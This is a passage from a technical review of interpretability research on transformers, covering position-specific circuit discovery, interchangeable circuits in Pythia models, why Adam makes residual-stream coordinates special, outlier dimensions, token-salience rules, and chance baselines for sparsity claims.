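The inner sum is signed, so a schema moves cancellation into the spans without removing it. In the schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote by hand for the names task, each name has its own span, but "to the store," is one span of four tokens and "gave a drink" is one of three. For each head, the value edge between these two spans sums over 12 token pairs. Cancellation there probably does little harm, since the names matter most for this task, but this is an assumption built into the schema and isn't tested.

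The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. Some prompts name Mary first and others name John first, so Haklay and colleagues split the data into two sets with a schema for each. One schema could cover both sets if the two names shared a span, but that would mix the signals from the right and wrong answer tokens, which the analyst most needs to keep apart.

Writing schemas by hand takes work and some knowledge of the model, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply them. In one version, Claude received only the prompts. In another, it also received a mask that marked tokens with a strong influence on the output, measured by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient. Tokens marked in many prompts got their own spans.

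The main results use the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, at least 92% of the labelled prompts followed the schema's rules, and a human annotator agreed with 81% to 100% of the labels. In individual runs, the share of prompts that followed the rules fell as low as 48%.

### Cancellation over prompts

The outer sum in the schema formula is also signed, so an edge that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others can still score near zero. Haklay and colleagues avoided this in their ranking test by taking absolute values within each prompt before summing over prompts.

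Michel, Levy and Neubig's 2019 importance score for attention heads took the absolute value of each example's score before averaging, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. Edge attribution patching and AtP\*, which came later, do the same.

Averaging absolute values has a drawback, because it keeps noise that signed averaging would remove. If an edge's score is pure noise with standard deviation $s$, its signed average over 500 prompts is typically about $0.04s$, while the average of its absolute values stays near $0.8s$ regardless of the number of prompts. Signed averages are therefore suited to finding edges that push the same way on every prompt, while absolute averages are suited to finding edges whose effect changes direction between prompts, as one would expect if different families of prompts use different circuits.

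### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues tested their circuits on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. Besides the names task, they used Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The third task, Winobias, tests for gender bias. In one example, a doctor offers apples to a nurse because "she had too many of them", and the model has to say whom "she" refers to. They kept only prompts on which the model gave the biased answer, here "nurse", because they wanted to find the components responsible for the bias.

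Their main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top prediction. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's metric value divided by the full model's.

| Task and model | Circuits with positions against those without | Claude's schemas against the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges | No significant difference with the mask |
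| Names, GPT-2 small | High faithfulness at a much smaller size | Closely matched |
| Names, Llama-3-8B | High faithfulness at a much smaller size | Slightly better in the main run, no clear difference over all runs |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | High faithfulness at a much smaller size | Comparable with the mask |

The Greater-Than results show that the placement of a schema's span boundaries affects circuit faithfulness. The human schema and the one made with the mask both split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits into one span, although only the last two determine which endings are valid. The resulting circuits were less faithful than those from the finer split at small sizes, but more faithful at larger ones.

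On Winobias, soft faithfulness drops steeply as the circuit grows, then rises. Near the drop, the circuit often gives the correct answer, "doctor", and only larger circuits reproduce the bias. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers. The model's answer seems to depend on a balance between opposing contributions, and a small circuit can include those favoring one answer before those favoring the other.

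These results are good evidence that circuits with positions are more compact, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding cancellation. Part of the gain is built into the comparison, because keeping an edge at all 12 positions of a Greater-Than prompt counts as 12 edges even if only one of them matters. The new method also selects links between positions individually. Testing a circuit without positions, with its edges ranked by sums of absolute attributions, would separate these causes. If it did nearly as well as the circuits with positions, cancellation would be the main problem. If it did no better than the usual version, the gain would come from being able to drop an edge at the positions where it isn't needed.

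### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

Two rankings can select different edges and still lead to the same explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found many such cases in a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words.

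The experiments used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The words in the prompts came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. With three samples of prompts for each combination of model and word frequency, this gave 75 circuits. Following standard practice, ACDC patched each edge at all token positions at once and removed it if the output hardly changed. This method doesn't sum scores over positions, but opposite effects at different positions can still offset each other in the output, and ACDC would then remove the edge.

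The prompt design limits this cancellation. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to the repeated words, and no position attends to later ones, so all activations before that point are identical too. Under edge attribution patching, every score at those positions would be zero, and at most five positions could contribute. If five scores had random signs, the size of their sum would be about 0.45 of their absolute total, compared with 0.26 for fifteen. In the names task, the corrupted prompt changes a name near the beginning, so nearly every position can contribute.

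Circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. On an overlap scale from 0 (no shared edges) to 1 (identical), the difference was 0.013 to 0.032. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models. An analyst who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits do the same thing. In the four larger models, the small core of edges common to all five conditions was less accurate than the full circuits, but the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. Repeated samples from one band gave even clearer evidence that different edges can perform the same function. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples, yet across all five models, circuits were about as accurate on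 another sample's test prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Two of the paper's other tests are weaker than they look. In one, a band's own edges were added to the common core, and the accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. The paper defines a band's own edges as those found in only one condition, and elsewhere it reports that such edges add almost nothing. Yet in this test the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. The test therefore seems to have included all edges outside the core. Several bands share many of those edges, so adding them should help all of those bands.

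In the other test, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But they report the result for the layer where the swap worked best, which in two of these models is the last layer. Swapping there transfers the finished answer regardless of how the model computed it, as in Rana's patching of the last layer of Qwen.

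The circuits aren't fully interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, which fits their explanation because the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger there.

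A control experiment makes the overall conclusion more convincing. It used small transformers trained either to copy a word from the prompt or to look up a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, removing attention heads disrupted only copying and removing feed-forward blocks disrupted only the lookup, so the two tasks used different components. The same procedure detected this difference in all six. Circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different tasks, and edges specific to one task did not help with the other. The procedure would probably have found mechanisms this different if the frequency bands had used them.

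### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Haklay and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Sentences in which tokens have different roles | Copying sequences of random words |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | Five Pythia models up to 1.4B |
| Choice of edges | Gradient estimates, separate for each position | Patching, one decision for all positions |
| Main measures | Overlap of rankings, agreement with the full model | Overlap of circuits, accuracy on other frequency bands |

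The first study shows that summing over positions changes which edges look important, and the second shows that circuits with different edges can do the same job. These findings concern different questions, so both can be true of the same model.

The second result makes the 17.1% less alarming, because it shows that replacing a sixth of the top edges need not change what a circuit computes. Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and two of its circuits from the same frequency band have an average overlap of 0.589. For circuits of equal size, that means about 26% of the edges in one are missing from the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough, since ACDC is much less stable from sample to sample than the rankings in GPT-2 small, where the control was 3.9%.

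However, the Pythia study doesn't rule out that positions matter. Two circuits with the same edges could use them at different positions, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say they didn't test for this.

They also found that the unit used in evaluation can hide such differences. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping all outgoing edges of every component in the common core, instead of only the selected edges, raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Keeping an edge at every position could also make a circuit look better than it is, by letting through information from positions the analyst never showed to be relevant.

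## Coordinates that carry the signal and coordinates that cancel

An edge score at a single token position is still a sum over coordinates, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The terms in this sum depend on the choice of axes, unlike scores for layers, heads and positions.

### The same dot product in other axes

Let $w$ be the output direction (the vector that scores a token), $c$ a component's output and $Q$ a rotation. Then

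$$(Qw)\cdot(Qc)=w^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,c=w\cdot c$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. The total stays the same while its terms change, as in this example with two coordinates:

| Axes | $w$ | $c$ | Terms | Sum | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (3, −2) | +3, −2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Turned by 45° | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, −3.54) | +1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the rotated axes, the first axis points along $w$, so only one term remains and nothing can cancel. Such axes exist for every output direction, in any number of dimensions.

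Other axes make the cancellation look as bad as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the absolute terms can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the retained share $R$ has the limits

$$|\cos\theta|\le R\le 1$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $c$. The lower limit applies when one axis bisects that angle and another lies at right angles to it in the same plane. If a component's output has a cosine of 0.05 with the output direction, its retained share over coordinates can be anything from 0.05 to 1. With many coordinates and randomly chosen axes, it is about 1.57 times the cosine as long as the cosine is small. In an arbitrary basis, then, a low retained share means only that the component writes mostly in directions that don't affect this output.

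Rotating the coordinates does not remove cancellation between heads. Each head's score is a dot product, which rotation leaves unchanged, so heads 10.0 and 10.7 of GPT-2 small still make contributions with opposite signs along the one remaining axis.

Cancellation among coordinates is a property of the model only if the model has a privileged basis, meaning that its computation depends on which axes are used. Feed-forward blocks have one by design because their activation function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so $g(Qx)$ generally differs from $Q\,g(x)$ for a rotation $Q$. The residual stream has almost no privileged basis. Blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match would not change any prediction. Normalization rescales individual coordinates, but we can fold its learned weights into the next matrix.

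### How training makes the axes special

This symmetry suggests that individual coordinates should be no more likely to encode information than random directions, but in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in trained models they are. They confidently ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

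Adam changes each parameter $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m_i$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly $\eta$. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves both parameters equally, along (1, 1). In axes turned so that the gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in either case.

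Caples and Neuhaus tested the explanation in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024). They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories and reproduced the unusually large coordinates seen in bigger models. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, the residual stream no longer had a privileged basis.

The two algorithms differ in more than their dependence on axes, so a better control keeps Adam and changes only its axes. *OrthoAdam*, an optimizer introduced in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, then converts the result back to the model's own basis. The paper measures the effect by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a vector's coordinates divided by the square of their average second power. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed values and 768 if only one of a vector's 768 coordinates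 is nonzero. OrthoAdam greatly reduced kurtosis and effectively removed the outliers, which is strong evidence that Adam's choice of axes causes them.

The axes also affect how well training works. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained GPT-2 with its 125 million parameters rotated, and Adam performed significantly worse. A full rotation matrix would have 125 million rows and columns, so the paper instead shuffled the parameters, arranged them in a three-dimensional block, rotated the block along each dimension, and repeated the procedure. This mixes parameters from all over the model, so the result doesn't show that the axes of the residual stream in particular help training.

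Adam can also make the coordinate axes special when they are no better than any others. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows this on a small problem, reconstructing a matrix from measurements. A general rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while swapping axes or flipping their signs changed nothing. Gradient descent gave the same solution in every case, up to rounding. But over twelve problems, Adam recovered the true matrix about as well with the rotation as without it. The GPT-2 experiment turned out differently, presumably because a transformer's loss has structure along its parameters that this problem lacks.

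The best-documented special coordinates are the outlier dimensions, whose values vary far more than those of other coordinates. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. The largest in GPT-2 had a variance of about 3,512 after fine-tuning, compared with 4.9 in BERT. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* summarizes evidence that the size of outlier dimensions is closely related to how often a token occurs in training, and that removing them substantially lowers performance on downstream tasks.

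Outlier coordinates can dilute the signal from other coordinates in measures of similarity. If two vectors share one coordinate of size 60 and their other 767 coordinates are unrelated values of typical size 1, their cosine is about 0.82, even though they agree in only one coordinate. This may be another reason Robbani found demographic information easier to read in single heads than in the residual stream. Subtracting the mean, which Robbani tried, removes a constant outlier but not one that varies between groups.

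This evidence is strong for a few unusual coordinates, but it doesn't show that the other several hundred are meaningful units. Coordinate-level results therefore still need a comparison with rotated axes.

### Norms and dot products in token salience

To show which words influenced a text classifier, researchers compute the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding and reduce that vector to one number. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared ways of doing this on models for which they knew the right answer. They took three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and comments labelled for toxicity) and added 20% more examples in which invented tokens determined the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

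1. A single token determines the label.
2. A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
3. The order of two tokens determines the label.

Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on test sets where every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The shortcut tokens must therefore have been the most important ones, so a good salience method should rank them at the top.

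Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes tokens in sequence. They measured precision, the share of the top one or two ranked tokens that were shortcut tokens. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the range in brackets.

| Rule | Formula for gradient $g$ and embedding $x$ | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
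| L2 norm | $\lVert g\rVert$ | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Dot product | $g\cdot x$ | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_i g_i$ | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |

A rule that works for one architecture can fail for another. In BERT, the norm found nearly all the shortcuts, and the other two rules did about equally poorly. In the LSTM, the dot product usually did best. It did worse than the norm only on the second kind of shortcut in long reviews, where its precision was 0.35 and the norm's was 0.50.

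In BERT, the norm's lead over the dot product is not the result of an unlucky choice of axes, although coordinates can cancel in the dot product and the mean but not in the norm. The dot product of gradient and embedding stays the same if both vectors rotate together, and so does the L2 norm. The mean does depend on the axes, because it is the dot product of the gradient with the vector $(1,1,\dots,1)$, divided by $n$, and nothing in the design of an embedding makes that direction meaningful. The L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, also depends on the axes, yet it performed just like the L2 norm.

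The average ranks suggest that the sign is a large part of the problem, because missed shortcut tokens tended to rank near the bottom, whereas random misses would have ranked near the middle. On short reviews, the mean put the single shortcut token first in 41% of texts, but the token's average rank was 12. Its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 20, and these texts have only about 20 tokens on average. For the dot product on long reviews, the same calculation gives an average rank of about 257 when it missed the token. Those texts have roughly 200 tokens, or somewhat more for BERT, which splits some words into pieces.

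The signed rules thus seem to have given many shortcut tokens strongly negative scores and so ranked them last. Ranking by the absolute value of the final score might have found many of these tokens without changing how the coordinates are added. Bastings and colleagues themselves suggest another reason for the difference between the architectures: BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

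The ranks also qualify some of the LSTM results. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, the mean had slightly higher precision than the norm (0.60 compared with 0.56). But to find both tokens, an analyst would have to read down to rank 21 on average with the mean, and only to rank 13 with the norm. The mean tended to put one token of the pair at the top and the other far down.

These results come from a single training run per model, but a precision of 0.87 or more in all nine BERT settings is convincing evidence for using the norm to find tokens that matter. Analysts still need a signed score to tell whether a token raised or lowered the output.

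### One coordinate that separates two classes

Some coordinates carry enough information to replace the whole vector. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to perform each task using only the highest-variance coordinate of the final sentence vector. They identified this coordinate from 500 training sentences, chose the threshold and direction that worked best on the training data, and applied the resulting rule to the validation data.

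On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the models fell into two groups. The loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Full vector | One coordinate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 | 87.8% | 85.9% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 85.4% | 82.9% | 3.0% |
| ALBERT | 91.3% | 88.2% | 3.4% |
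| Pythia-70M | 80.1% | 62.9% | 21.5% |
| BERT | 90.1% | 69.7% | 22.7% |
| DistilBERT | 86.5% | 66.1% | 23.5% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 59.7% | 35.7% |

The text of the paper gives RoBERTa's loss as 33.67%, but the accuracies in its table give 35.67%.

These groups don't carry over to every task. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Pythia-410M lost 33.7% and did no better than guessing. The highest-variance coordinate also isn't always the most informative. Using BERT's fifth-largest outlier lost only 0.56% on QNLI, but Rudman and colleagues found it by testing every coordinate, which makes the best result look slightly better than it is.

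Combining a coordinate like the one in Pythia-410M with others does not improve accuracy, and an unweighted sum or average over hundreds of coordinates could hide its signal. A trained classifier avoids this problem by giving useful coordinates more weight, so the full vector can perform well even when most of its coordinates are uninformative.

The result is weaker evidence that the model stores the answer along its own axes. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, and if the gap is large enough, almost any direction will separate them. Suppose the class averages are 100 standard deviations apart in a space of 768 coordinates, with equal noise in every direction. A typical coordinate then has a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the averages would classify about 96% of examples correctly. Applying the same rule to random directions would show how much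 of the performance depends on the axes.

Two findings do suggest that the axes matter. The accuracy of a threshold on one coordinate rose strongly with that coordinate's variance, and the same outliers recurred across tasks and random seeds. GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to reuse coordinates that were already unusual. But threshold accuracy, like Robbani's fidelity, measures what an analyst can read from a coordinate, and the model's own classifier may use other coordinates.

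### Sparse channels inside dense heads

Attribution scores for coordinates can be compared directly with scores for heads. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, did this for ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Their method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal unit contributed to the model's top answer. In each attention block, they took the outputs of all 12 heads before the final output matrix, which gives 768 channels, 64 per head. They added up each channel's contributions over all image patches and measured how unevenly the total was spread, using the Hoyer index:

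$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

The index is 0 if all $n$ scores have the same size and 1 if only one score is nonzero. Melander and colleagues calculated it for the 768 channels, for the 12 sums over real heads, and for 12 sums over randomly grouped channels.

The real heads were only slightly sparser than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. Single channels were much sparser, with an index that sometimes exceeded 0.5. Melander and colleagues conclude that heads in this model are hardly specialized, because the channels that matter are spread over all of them.

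As a chance baseline, independent normal scores have an index of 0.21 for 768 channels and 0.26 for 12 heads. Adding 64 channels together mixes strong and weak ones and makes the sums more alike, so even random groups lose most of the sparsity. Real heads lose nearly as much, whereas their totals would have stayed sparse if the strong channels had clustered in one or two heads. The loss of sparsity is mainly dilution, although the sums are signed, so channels within a head can also cancel.

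A contribution is also roughly an activation multiplied by a gradient, and multiplication makes scores more uneven. If the two factors are independent and normally distributed, the index for 768 channels is about 0.38. Multiplication alone could explain much of the finding that attention contributions were 0.1 to 0.2 sparser than activations, but it doesn't explain index values above 0.5.

The architecture does not fix the axes of a head's channels, just as it does not fix the coordinates of the stream. The head's value and output matrices can absorb any rotation of its 64 channels. Such a rotation would leave the head's total unchanged but could make the channels less sparse. Randomly rotating each head's channels and recomputing the index would show whether training has aligned the contributions with the original axes.

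The study also shows why contributions need a sign. In the deeper half of ViT-B, Melander and colleagues removed the residual-stream coordinates most active for a given class, and this hurt other classes more than the class itself. The result suggests that some coordinates represent a class but lower its score, much as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to a name and suppresses it. Removing the coordinates with the largest positive contributions hurt the intended class more.

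In ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention, positive and negative contributions also offset each other within single channels. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of the image tended to have equally large negative contributions in others. This correlation weakened in later layers, so a channel's net score understates its activity more in early layers than in late ones. The paper's main text separates positive from negative contributions before summing over the image, but a formula in its supplement separates them only after summing, when opposing contributions within the channel have already cancelled.

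Neurons in feed-forward blocks are a safer unit than the channels of a head, because the activation function fixes their axes. In ViT-B, neuron contributions became almost maximally sparse toward the last layers, then less sparse in the final layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., 2026) reports that circuits in language models are sparse when neurons are the units. A score for a whole feed-forward block would then combine a few strong neurons with thousands of weak ones.

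### How many coordinates a random direction needs

Claims about sparsity in the residual stream need the same kind of baseline. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In four models, between 51.0% and 54.3% of the coordinates accounted for 95% of its squared length. The remaining coordinates, nearly half of the total, accounted for only 5%, which may look like concentration without a baseline.

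A random direction gives nearly the same result. Let the coordinates be independent draws $x$ from a standard normal distribution, and discard all those smaller in size than a cutoff $c$. The discarded coordinates should hold 5% of the squared length:

$$\int_{-c}^{c}x^2\,\varphi(x)\,dx = 0.05$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, and the average squared coordinate is 1, so the integral is the discarded share. The solution is $c\approx0.593$. The share of coordinates that remain is

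$$P(|x|>0.593)\approx 0.553$$

so a random Gaussian direction needs about 55% of its coordinates. Squaring causes this, because it makes small coordinates almost irrelevant to the length. A coordinate of 0.3 is nearly a third of a typical one but contributes only 9% as much squared length.

The measured values are 1 to 4 percentage points below this baseline. With 3,000 coordinates, chance moves the figure by about 0.6 points, so the lowest values probably reflect some real concentration. But a single figure close to the baseline doesn't show that the direction is sparse.

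It doesn't rule out important outliers either, because the 95% measure hardly responds to them. If a handful of coordinates held a quarter of the squared length and the rest were Gaussian, the share of coordinates needed to reach 95% of the squared length would fall only from 55% to 51%. The share needed to reach half the squared length is more sensitive, and would fall from about 12% to about 6%.

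### A few directions against thousands

An analyst can also look for concentration without relying on the model's axes. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, divides the stream into groups of directions instead of coordinates. The division starts from the prediction direction, which is the output vector of the token that the model currently predicts:

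1. Remove the part of each stream vector that points along the prediction direction.
2. Find the few directions along which the remaining vectors differ most between prompts.
3. Remove these as well, and find the next most variable group.
4. Treat everything left over, which spans thousands of directions, as the complement.

The number of directions in the second step depends on how evenly the variance is spread. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the effective number is

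$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally. For questions with one-word answers, the average was about 4 in ten models whose streams have between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates. Prompts that invited a longer continuation raised the average to 13.6, so the number depends on the prompts as well as the model.

Guda then changed one group of directions at a time at an early layer and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Randomizing the roughly four most variable directions gave a KL divergence of 0.052, and halving the size of the component in the remaining directions gave 0.047. A score averaged over all directions would dilute those four, since they are only about a tenth of a per cent of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

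But the two interventions aren't equivalent, because randomizing a vector destroys its direction while halving preserves it. Because every later block normalizes the stream before reading it, halving nearly the whole stream is much like leaving it alone and doubling the few directions outside the complement, along with everything later layers write. When Guda scrambled the complement's direction and roughly preserved its length, the divergence averaged 2.8, more than fifty times the effect of randomizing the four directions. Most of the information the model needs is thus in the complement. If the complement has 4,000 directions, each of the four still matters almost twenty times as much as an average direction in the complement, although such effects only roughly add up.

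Later layers also partly undo the randomization. The randomized part started more than 90 degrees from its original direction, but in eight of the ten models it was back within 2 degrees shortly before the output. The divergence of 0.052 therefore underestimates how much the model relies on these four directions, just as the effect of removing a name mover underestimates its role when backup heads compensate.

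Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, finds important directions from the model's weights. The map scores how well one component can read what another writes:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The first component writes to the stream with the matrix $W$, the second reads from it with the matrix $R$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating the stream changes both matrices but leaves their product and all three norms the same, so $C$ doesn't depend on the axes. If one side has a random orientation, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ coordinates, which corresponds to a chance level of about 0.036 for $C$ in GPT-2 small.

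Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from chance, as some were strongly coupled and others avoided each other's directions. Wang pooled the scores of all heads to find two directions important for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of that ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They differ from the outlier coordinates and from the directions of highest variance, so looking only for unusually large values would have missed them.
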